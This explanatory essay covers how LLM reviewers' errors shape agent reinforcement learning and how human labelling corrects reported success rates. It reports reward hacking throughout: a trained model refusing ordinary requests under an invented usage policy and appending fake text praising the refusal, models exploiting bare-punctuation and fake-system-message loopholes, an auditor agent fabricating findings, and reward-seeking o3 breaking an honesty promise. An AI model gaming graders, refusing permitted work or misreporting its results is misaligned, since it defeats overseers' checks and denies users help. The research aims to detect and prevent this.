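Some of a reviewer's mistakes only slow an agent's learning, but the agent can learn to exploit others. Suppose an agent manages Bob's calendar, and one reviewer passes a random 10% of its failed runs. The agent can't learn to get more failures passed, because nothing it does affects which ones the reviewer picks. A second reviewer also passes 10% of the failed runs, but only those that end with the agent writing that it has double-checked the calendar. The agent can learn to write that every time. On the runs already collected, both reviewers have the same false-pass rate, so measuring how often they agree with people wouldn't distinguish them.

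### Random errors slow learning

Suppose a reviewer gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It passes a good run with probability t, the true-pass rate, and a bad run with probability f, the false-pass rate. A good run then earns t × 1 + (1 − t) × 0 = t on average, and a bad run earns f. The difference is

expected reward gap = t − f

A reviewer's gap is the share of good runs it passes minus the share of bad runs it passes. A perfect reviewer has a gap of 1, and one that passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones has a gap of 0.7. While the gap is positive, good runs earn more reward on average, so training pushes the agent toward them. A reviewer that flips a coin has a gap of zero and teaches the agent nothing. If the gap is negative, training makes the agent worse.

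GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a good run's average advantage exceeds a bad run's by (t − f) ÷ √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all runs that the reviewer passes. The table applies this formula to the 90%/20% reviewer.

| Share of runs that are good | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with errors | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

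The same reviewer errors do more harm when the agent rarely succeeds. In the second row, two thirds of the rewards go to bad runs, because bad runs are nine times as common as good ones. On average the agent still learns in the right direction, because any one bad run is less likely to earn a reward than a good run.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of bad answers, p, changes as GRPO training continues:

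rate of change of p = −η × (t − f) ÷ √(q(1 − q)) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning, and the direction depends only on the sign of t − f. If t − f is positive, p falls towards zero, and the reviewer's noise affects only how long that takes. The formula also gives zero when p is 1, since a model that never produces a good answer has nothing for the reward to reinforce.

Wrongly failing good answers slows the last stage of training most. Nearly every answer is good by then, so most of the answers the reviewer fails are good ones. To halve the remaining share of bad answers, total training has to increase to about 2 times its current amount, compared with 1.4 times if the reviewer never fails a good answer.

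Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and adding random errors to the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the theory for random errors, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can learn to cause the errors.

A reviewer that is accurate on average can still train an agent to fail. Suppose it passes 90% of good runs and 5% of ordinary failures, but 95% of one unusual kind of failure that initially makes up 1% of all failures. Its false-pass rate is then about 6%, and the reward gap between good runs and failures is 0.84, which looks safe. But the unusual failure receives an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a good run, so training favours that failure over success. As it becomes more common, the false-pass rate rises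 and the reward gap eventually turns negative.

### Phone agents trained by different reviewers

In the MobileJudgeBench study, Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent separately with each of four sources of reward. One was the rule-based checker built into AndroidWorld, a set of Android tasks. The other three were LLM reviewers that used the study's simple prompt, each with a different model. The researchers kept everything else about the training the same and repeated it with three random seeds.

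The first two numeric columns below compare each source's verdicts with human labels on AndroidWorld runs. The false-pass rates and reward gaps follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last column gives the agent's best success rate on the easy tasks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | True passes | False passes | Reward gap | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 87.2% | 1% | 0.86 | 54.6% |
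| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 93.6% | 9% | 0.85 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 75.6% | 3% | 0.72 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 93.6% | 14% | 0.79 | 39.9% |

More accurate reviewers trained better agents, and the order was the same on the full set of 116 tasks, where success ranged from 26.4% to 36.8%. However, random noise doesn't easily explain the size of the differences. The rule-based checker and GPT-5-mini had almost the same reward gap, but the agents they trained were 9.2 percentage points apart. One reason may be that the rule-based checker also measured success in the final test, so its agent had trained on the same standard used to test it. GPT-5-mini's errors may also have been consistent enough for its agent to learn them.

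GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as reviewers, but GPT-5.2 failed more good runs and Qwen passed more bad ones. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better when each agent was measured at its best point in training. This fits the idea that false passes do more harm than false fails. The noise formula also gives the idea some support. If 10% of runs are good, the formula gives a signal of about 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 for Qwen, despite Qwen's larger reward gap. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues regard the result as only suggestive.

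### Models that learned to deceive their reviewers

Researchers at Meta and Yale ran longer training and saw much worse results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied written answers to general requests, for which no outcome checker exists. Their experiment had three stages:

1. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. It served as the reference judge, standing in for the human standard.
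2. Smaller models learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.
3. Three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained by GRPO to earn high scores from the small reviewers. The reference judge then scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

Every model trained with a non-reasoning reviewer ended up severely reward hacking. Its score from the small reviewer rose, usually to the maximum of 9, while its score from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger reviewers delayed this fall but did not prevent it.

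The models trained with reasoning reviewers seemed to do far better. Their scores from the reference judge kept rising and improved suddenly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. When the researchers read answers from one of the best of these models, they found that it had learned to deceive the reference judge as well. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and invented a usage policy that forbade them. It then added text that appeared to come after the end of the answer and praised the refusal as correct. The model used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the researchers read.

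The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. This 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The other two models did not reach scores this high. The 8-billion-parameter model ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%.

The reviewers' agreement with the reference judge on finished answers did not predict the collapses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest non-reasoning reviewer scored 0.88, yet models trained with it collapsed visibly. The smaller of the two main reasoning reviewers scored 0.86 and led to a hidden collapse. A reasoning reviewer that had never seen the reference judge's reasoning scored 0.85, and models trained with it also collapsed visibly. A likely explanation for the difference is that a reviewer taught to reason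 like the reference judge also picks up its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one works on the other.

This is strong evidence against using a second language model as the only check on the first. A person would have seen the problem after reading a few of these refusals. But the reference judge was also a model, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the trained models would satisfy people.

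### Predicting which loophole a model will find

A reviewer can have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that developers can often predict the first one it will exploit. A false pass can only affect training if the model produces the faulty answer and the reviewer accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = responses per training step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the reviewer accepts it

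If a training step contains 256 responses, the model produces a pattern in 4% of them and the reviewer accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6 rewarded responses per step. If the model produces a pattern only once in 10,000 responses, the exposure is about 0.03 even when the reviewer always accepts it, so the pattern would be rewarded about once in 40 steps.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using an LLM reviewer to compare each response with the correct answer. The researchers studied 14 kinds of response that contain no real solution, including bare punctuation, unsupported claims to be correct, fake system messages, and opening words of reasoning with nothing after them. Some LLM reviewers accepted some of these responses on more than 60% of problems.

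The model almost never produced such responses by itself, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data at different rates. This varied how often the model produced a pattern while the reviewer stayed the same. The researchers recorded each exposure before reinforcement learning began.

The model learned to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the reviewer accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in 2. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, the one with the higher exposure came first every time.

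Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, patterns that took over did so after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. At six rewards a step, that would take roughly 40 to 130 steps, or fewer if the pattern spreads. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within the 300 steps of training.

A more accurate reviewer wasn't always safer. One reviewer, specially trained to check mathematics, scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from. But it accepted bare punctuation as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. The model in training exploited the specialised reviewer in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

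### Why hard tasks are riskier

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The GRPO formula explains why. If the reviewer accepts a share q of the responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

(1 − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

This gives the 2.65 in the earlier example, where the only pass among eight attempts was false. If the reviewer accepts seven of eight, each accepted attempt gets 0.38. A false pass on a hard problem is often the only reward in its group, so it changes the model much more than a false pass in a group where most attempts pass.

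Lyu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which multiplies these figures by √(7/8). Early in training, the vulnerable reviewers accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% to easy ones. Each accepted response was then worth 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

Rejected responses matter too. If the reviewer accepts a pattern with probability a, its expected advantage is

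(a − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

A pattern that the reviewer accepts 60% of the time gets (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.40 = +1.0 on the hard problems, so it spreads. On the easy problems it gets (0.60 − 0.65) ÷ 0.48 = −0.1, so it slowly disappears. An empty answer can therefore spread even if it scores lower than a correct one, as long as it scores higher than the model's average attempt, which is easy when most attempts fail.

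This also explains why one loophole can replace another. Once the first pattern fills most of the groups, the average rises to that pattern's own acceptance rate. After that, only a pattern that the reviewer accepts more often can gain. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate took over, and the original exposure figures did not predict it.

Similar calculations work outside mathematics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how safety-relevant behaviours change during reinforcement learning by multiplying a behaviour's initial frequency by its average advantage under the reward. Across 318 training runs, this gave better predictions than initial frequency alone. The report covers intended rewards as well as loopholes, so it supports the general account of how behaviour spreads more than any particular prediction about hacking.

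An agent can even pick up habits that didn't help it earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology to such cases. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in the runs that training reinforces. If the calendar agent tends to open other people's calendars unnecessarily in its successful runs, it may learn to do that more often, even though the reviewer never checked for this.

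### Learning to work out what the grader wants

A more general lesson would be to work out what the grader will accept and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking with two examples. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any idea of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it considers cheating on the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly. It behaves well, but its behaviour would change if it thought the cheating would pass.

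This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training, and trained two copies of each. One copy was trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They used training documents because a model that reads this information in a prompt may act as if it is being tested.

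In one task the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on programming style. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the versions differed much less. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

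Højmark and colleagues also found that training a model to cheat in one way can have wider effects. They tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on software tests. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards what it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

These experiments don't show that false passes by LLM reviewers cause reward-seeking. But a reward-seeking agent would probably find false passes more easily, because it would produce answers that suit the reviewer more often from the start instead of having to find them by chance. This is close to Christiano's warning that models adjust to what they believe an evaluator wants.

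The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so the failed replication doesn't show which difference matters.

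Variety in the training tasks may be one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at one task. A trick that works only on that task can earn a reward in all 1,000. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick specific to one task can help in only 10, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 1,000.

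A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant by the end of training, even if they are very rare at first. Developers normally add variety to teach agents general skills. If the prediction is right, training on more kinds of task won't by itself prevent reward-seeking.

### How far the results apply to agents

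The clearest experiments on learned errors used short answers and small models. Lyu and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without planting, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the reviewer had accepted all 19. Exposure predicts which planted loophole comes first, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often loopholes arise naturally.

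Agents often produce failures that look like successes, as some of the false claims in AgentRewardBench did, so such failures may not need to be planted. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent fails 60% of the 256 runs in a training step and the reviewer passes 9% of the failures, as GPT-5-mini did on AndroidWorld. The step then has about 14 false passes. The agent may learn little from them if they all have different causes. But if a third depend on the same false claim, that claim's exposure is over 4, which would have been enough for a takeover in the mathematics experiment. The threshold for agents could be quite different.

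Reviewers of agents can have better evidence than reviewers of essays, though, because some can inspect the files and records the agent changed. The deceptive refusals in the Meta and Yale study worked on reviewers that saw only the request and the model's own text.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models over many turns and find bad behaviour that the researchers had planted. They tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the agent hacked both by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. An agent that works in many steps can therefore learn to write a convincing report instead of doing the work.

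Other agents have improved under LLM reviewers without an obvious collapse, including the web agent that Yang and colleagues trained and the phone agents in MobileJudgeBench. But their training may have been too short to reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues' reviewer gave 43,200 verdicts in a typical run, while the reviewers in the Meta and Yale study had graded at least 700,000 answers before scores suddenly rose. As agent training gets longer, early success is weaker evidence that the agent will keep improving under its reviewer.

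### Defences and the evidence for them

In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues tried several obvious remedies that did not work, including larger non-reasoning reviewers, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and detailed scoring criteria written by the reference judge. The criteria raised a reviewer's agreement with the reference judge from 0.88 to 0.90, but the model still learned to exploit that reviewer. The deceptive refusals also still worked on the reference judge after rules against them were added to its prompt.

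Blocking a known loophole helps only briefly if there are others. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the winning pattern, another took its place, and the rule delayed the first exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps. Starting with a reviewer that has few loopholes is more useful. One small model built for checking answers accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model in training never exploited it. Among newer general models, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, but the slightly older Qwen3.6-35B accepted one on 85%.

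A developer can measure exposure before training by sampling the agent's responses and showing the reviewer the faulty patterns in them. In the mathematics experiment, this took 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. The audit covers only patterns someone has thought to look for, and the developer has to repeat it once the agent has changed.

Requiring several reviews to pass a run cuts false passes but weakens learning. In MobileJudgeBench, requiring five of the six votes instead of three would cut the false-pass rate from about 12% to 4%, according to a calculation from the published figures. It would also reduce the reward gap from 0.82 to 0.64. The stricter rule could still be worthwhile on hard tasks, where false passes do the most damage. But all six votes came from GPT-5-mini with different prompts, so an agent that learned to fool that model might get all six.

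Developers could also protect against reviewer mistakes by using LLM reviewers on tasks where the agent already succeeds fairly often and keeping outcome checkers for the hardest tasks. The advantage formula and the mathematics results support this, although nobody has tested it on agents. It would also limit the use of LLM reviewers on the tasks where developers most want agents to gain new abilities.

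Comparing two runs instead of scoring each one has given mixed results. Rosu and Wang found that the reward was harder to hack when they switched to a reviewer that compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the agent made too many false accusations. Their final agent scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused a harmless model. In the Meta and Yale study, comparisons did not prevent deception. The trained model added invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them. Comparisons may have worked better for Rosu and Wang because they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what a good investigation should find.

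Developers can also add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating, but the agent may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that when the monitor detects a hack, training should store the resulting changes in a separate set of parameters, which developers remove at the end. In the paper's experiments, this also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

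Another approach is to make the agent less inclined to cheat. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a broader reinforcement-learning run. The resulting model did better on reward-hacking evaluations that differed from its training. A reward-seeking model might do well on such evaluations by recognising what they reward, so a test like that of Højmark and colleagues would strengthen the evidence.

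### Separating noise from learned errors

Researchers could measure how much damage learned errors do by training three copies of one agent on the same long tasks, all with reliable outcome checkers. The first copy would get its reward from the checkers, the second from an LLM reviewer, and the third from the checkers' verdicts with random errors added. Throughout training, the researchers would adjust these random errors to match the LLM reviewer's false-pass and false-fail rates on a fixed set of runs from the start of training.

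If the second and third copies did equally well, the reviewer's mistakes would be acting as noise, and more training could make up for them. If the second copy fell behind while its reviewer reported rising success, it would be learning the reviewer's mistakes. The training should run for several hundred thousand verdicts and include hard tasks, since shorter or easier training could miss the effect. Researchers should also record the exposure of common false passes at the start, and have people read some of each copy's runs, because an agent can find flaws in an outcome checker too. Repeating the experiment with larger models and more varied tasks would test whether reward-seeking makes the problem worse.

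## How much human checking does an LLM reviewer still need?

People can correct the success rate that an LLM reviewer reports for thousands of runs by labeling a random sample of a few hundred, if they take a new sample as the agent changes. Finding the individual runs that the reviewer misjudged takes much more reading, and no current method finds them all.

### Errors that more runs don't remove

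Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts and 60% succeed. An LLM reviewer passes 95% of the successful attempts and 20% of the failed ones.

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Bad runs | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

The reviewer reports a success rate of 65%, which is 5 percentage points too high. Reviewing another 10,000 runs would give about the same rate, because the error comes from the reviewer's mistakes, not chance.

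The same reviewer can report a success rate that is too high or too low, depending on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeded 10% of the time, the reviewer would report 27.5%, because most runs would be bad and it passes a fifth of bad runs. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the reviewer would report 87.5%, because it would fail more good runs than it passed bad ones. With these error rates, the reported rate is correct only when the true rate is 80%.

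### Correcting from known error rates

If a developer knows the reviewer's true-pass rate t and false-pass rate f, a formula recovers the true success rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the example, this is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM reviewers and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of the result.

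In practice people have to label some runs to estimate t and f, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. The variance is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t) ÷ m₁] ÷ (t − f)²

where p is the reported rate, n is the number of runs reviewed, θ is the true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good runs that people labelled. A random 500 of the 10,000 runs would include about 200 bad and 300 good ones. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then about 1.9 percentage points. Most of it comes from uncertainty about f, since people have labelled only 200 bad runs.

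Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set and then choosing how many more good and bad cases to label. In this example the best split is about 275 bad and 225 good, but it lowers the standard error only to 1.85 points. This split is also hard to arrange, because nobody knows which runs are bad until someone has read them.

The denominator, t − f, is the reward gap from the discussion of reinforcement learning. When this gap is small, the formula magnifies every error. With a gap of 0.2, a 1-point error in the reported rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the gap and its uncertainty alongside any corrected rate.

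### Correcting from a random sample

There is a simpler correction that doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample of the runs, and the developer adds the average difference between their verdicts and the reviewer's:

true rate ≈ reported rate + average of (human verdict − reviewer's verdict)

Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and take each run's correct score minus the reviewer's score. Among 500 random runs, there should be about 15 good runs that the reviewer failed (+1 each) and 40 bad runs that it passed (−1 each). The difference for the other 445 is zero. The average difference is (15 − 40) ÷ 500, or −5 percentage points, which lowers the pass rate from 65% to a corrected 60%.

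This needs fewer human labels than ignoring the reviewer, because the differences vary less than the human verdicts. The variance of the differences is 0.03 + 0.08 − 0.05² = 0.1075, while that of the verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With 500 labels, the standard error is √(0.1075 ÷ 500), or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 63%. Without the reviewer, people would have to label about 1,100 runs for the same precision. At five minutes a run, using the reviewer saves about 50 hours.

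Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the reviewer's contribution by a factor chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. If the verdicts are uninformative, the factor is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. In the example, the best factor is about 0.8 and the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

Both corrections assume the human labels are correct. If people wrongly accepted 10% of the bad runs, the corrected rate would be 64% instead of 60%, and labelling more runs would not reduce the error. Having a second person read part of the sample may therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

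### Where to spend the labels

Kim treats the problem as a two-stage survey. The LLM reviewer judges every run, and people then judge a subset chosen with known probabilities. The number of labels people need depends on R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the reviewer's verdicts explain. If people working alone would need n* labels, then with the reviewer they need at least

n* × (1 − R²)

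however many runs the reviewer judges. In the 10,000-run example, R² is about 0.59 and n* is about 1,100, so the minimum is about 450 labels. The 500 labels above are already close to that. Generating more runs for the reviewer to judge would save almost nothing, whereas a better reviewer would lower the minimum.

People can also label a larger share of the runs where the reviewer is less predictable, but the results then need weighting. If a run had a one in ten chance of being chosen, the difference between its human and reviewer judgements counts ten times, since the run stands for ten similar ones. Without the weights, the result would be biased towards the kinds of runs that people read most.

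Kim gives an example with 1,000 items split into two equal groups, where R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The goal is to match the precision that 200 human ratings would give without an LLM reviewer.

| Design | Ratings in the predictable group | Ratings in the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Same rate in both groups | about 51 | about 51 | about 101 |
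| Poor allocation | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The middle row follows from Kim's formula. The best allocation saves only about seven ratings over sampling both groups equally, while the poor one nearly doubles the number needed. In the larger set of designs Kim compared, uneven allocation saved at most 12.9%, and only about 2% when the two R² values were 0.6 and 0.3. A developer who doesn't know where the reviewer is unreliable therefore loses little by sampling at random.

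Kim's formula needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overstates how predictable the reviewer is, people will label too few runs, so Kim advises planning with a low estimate.

### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

Developers may prefer to keep labelling until the result is clear instead of fixing the number of labels in advance. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable if someone recalculates it after each label and stops when it looks decisive, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated this by checking an interval after each of 3,000 runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. A confidence sequence, a kind of interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider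 at the end.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine such intervals with a method for choosing what people label:

1. LLM reviewers judge each new item.
2. Software uses their verdicts and the earlier human labels to estimate how uncertain the human verdict is. If people have accepted half of similar items, the uncertainty is high. If they have accepted 95%, it is low.
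3. The software sets the probability of asking a person in proportion to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum. In the example just given, the first item would be about 2.3 times as likely to go to a person.
4. A random draw decides whether a person labels the item.
5. The software updates the interval, and the developer can stop at any point.

To calculate the interval, the software places imaginary bets against each possible success rate, starting with a stake of 1 for each. If a rate is the true one, the bets against it are fair, and the chance that its stake ever grows to 20 is at most one in twenty. The software rules out every rate whose stake has reached 20, and the remaining rates form a 95% interval. The 95% guarantee covers the whole sequence of bets, so it holds whenever the developer stops.

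Gao and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often an LLM judge agreed with people on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The judge agreed with them about 62% of the time. An interval 10 percentage points wide for this rate required about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. The interval's validity depends on the random draws, not on the quality of the reviewers. It remained valid in a simulation where all three reviewers failed together on about 8% of items.

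The choice of which items to label made less difference. In simulations, the adaptive rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform random sampling. Choosing items on which the reviewers disagreed did markedly worse than random sampling, probably because it gives too few labels to items on which the reviewers agree but the human verdict is uncertain.

### Why old labels fail when the agent changes

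Developers would like to reuse their existing labels because new ones are expensive. This works if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. Suppose the agent improves until 80% of its runs succeed, while the reviewer still passes 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. The reviewer then passes 80% of all runs, and the formula with the old error rates correctly gives (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The old average difference of −5 points would be wrong, because it depends on the mix of good and bad runs. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula for this reason.

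But training can change the error rates too. Suppose the agent gets no better but learns to write that it has double-checked its work, and the reviewer now passes 50% of the bad runs. The true success rate is still 60%, but the reviewer passes 77% of all runs. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.77 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75, or 76%, so the developer sees a false 16-point improvement. If people checked a new random sample, they would find a success rate about 17 points below the reviewer's on average, and subtracting that from 77% gives the correct 60%.

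Fiedler found that a reviewer's error rates differed this much between two real models' answers to multiple-choice questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the reviewer, the gap between true-pass and false-pass rates in biology was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In mathematics it was 0.64 and 0.67. When Fiedler used one set of calibration labels for both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In a simulation where the gap was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was less accurate than no correction.

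Error rates may also depend on run length, which often changes during training. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three reviewers passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs could involve harder tasks.

A developer could try to allow for this by estimating error rates separately for each kind of run. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, one for each combination of four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. They compared using corrections based on old labels against labelling a random 12% of the new runs.

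| Labels | New runs of a kind with enough old labels | Average error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 old labels | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 4,800 old labels | 80% | 7.7 points |
| Random 12% of the new runs | Not needed | About 2 points |

Even 4,800 old labels included too few examples of some kinds of run that the new agent often produced. The random sample avoids this problem because it comes from the runs the developer wants to measure. The paper doesn't give the number of new runs, so we can't tell from the table whether the random sample used fewer labels. The data were also simulated, so the errors may be larger or smaller for real agents.

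More LLM verdicts are a poor substitute for new human labels. If a reviewer judges a certain kind of run correctly only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three independent attempts is right only 35% of the time. In theory, a developer can estimate the error rates of three different reviewers from their pattern of agreement, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. When Ameur and colleagues simulated reviewers whose mistakes were increasingly alike, the average error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. When people labelled a random 10% of the runs, the error stayed below 1 point. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, and a developer can't tell from the verdicts alone how alike their mistakes are.

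New labels also have to come from an agent that isn't changing. The guarantees for adaptive labelling assume a fixed success rate, so a developer should save a copy of the agent during training and measure that copy.

### Finding individual bad runs

These corrections don't change the verdict on runs that people haven't read. In the original example, a random sample of 500 runs includes about 40 of the 800 false passes. The developer then knows that the true success rate is about 60%, but the other 760 bad runs still count as successes and may earn a reward in training. The sample also has a 61% chance of missing a dangerous fault that occurs in one run in a thousand.

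A developer can find more of the bad runs by sending people the runs on which the reviewer seems unreliable. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method of this kind for choosing the better of two texts. A cheap model judges first and gives its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model judges instead. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a developer could then send the case to a person.

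Software sets the thresholds using human labels, 500 in the main experiment. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it as long as the labels give statistical confidence that disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10% on comparisons of summaries, the system decided 55.7% of cases and kept disagreement within the limit in 90.8% of trials. When GPT-4 judged every case, disagreement exceeded the limit in every trial. People would still have to judge the remaining 44% of cases, which would be a lot of work.

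The method depends on a good measure of confidence. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4's own probabilities, its confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of about 22 points on one benchmark, mostly because it was overconfident. They cut the gap to under 10 points by showing the model examples from five annotators in turn and checking whether its verdict stayed the same. The guarantee is still an average over the cases the system decides, and it applies only to cases like those in the calibration set.

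Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, used similar rules for agent runs. Their benchmark tests whether agents keep to a company's policies when users or documents push them to do otherwise. In one scenario, an agent may share a confidential report with finance staff but needs a manager's approval to send it outside the company. Software first checks what the agent did, such as whether it shared the file. LLM reviewers then answer the questions that the software can't settle, such as whether a refusal was justified. A run goes to a person if

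- the reviewers reach materially different verdicts,
- a reviewer's confidence is below a threshold,
- something went wrong in the software and its effect on the outcome is unclear, or
- the evidence supports more than one interpretation.

The person receives only the disputed part of the run, with the relevant policy, the state of the files before and after, and the verdicts so far. This should make reading faster, although seeing the verdicts may influence their judgment.

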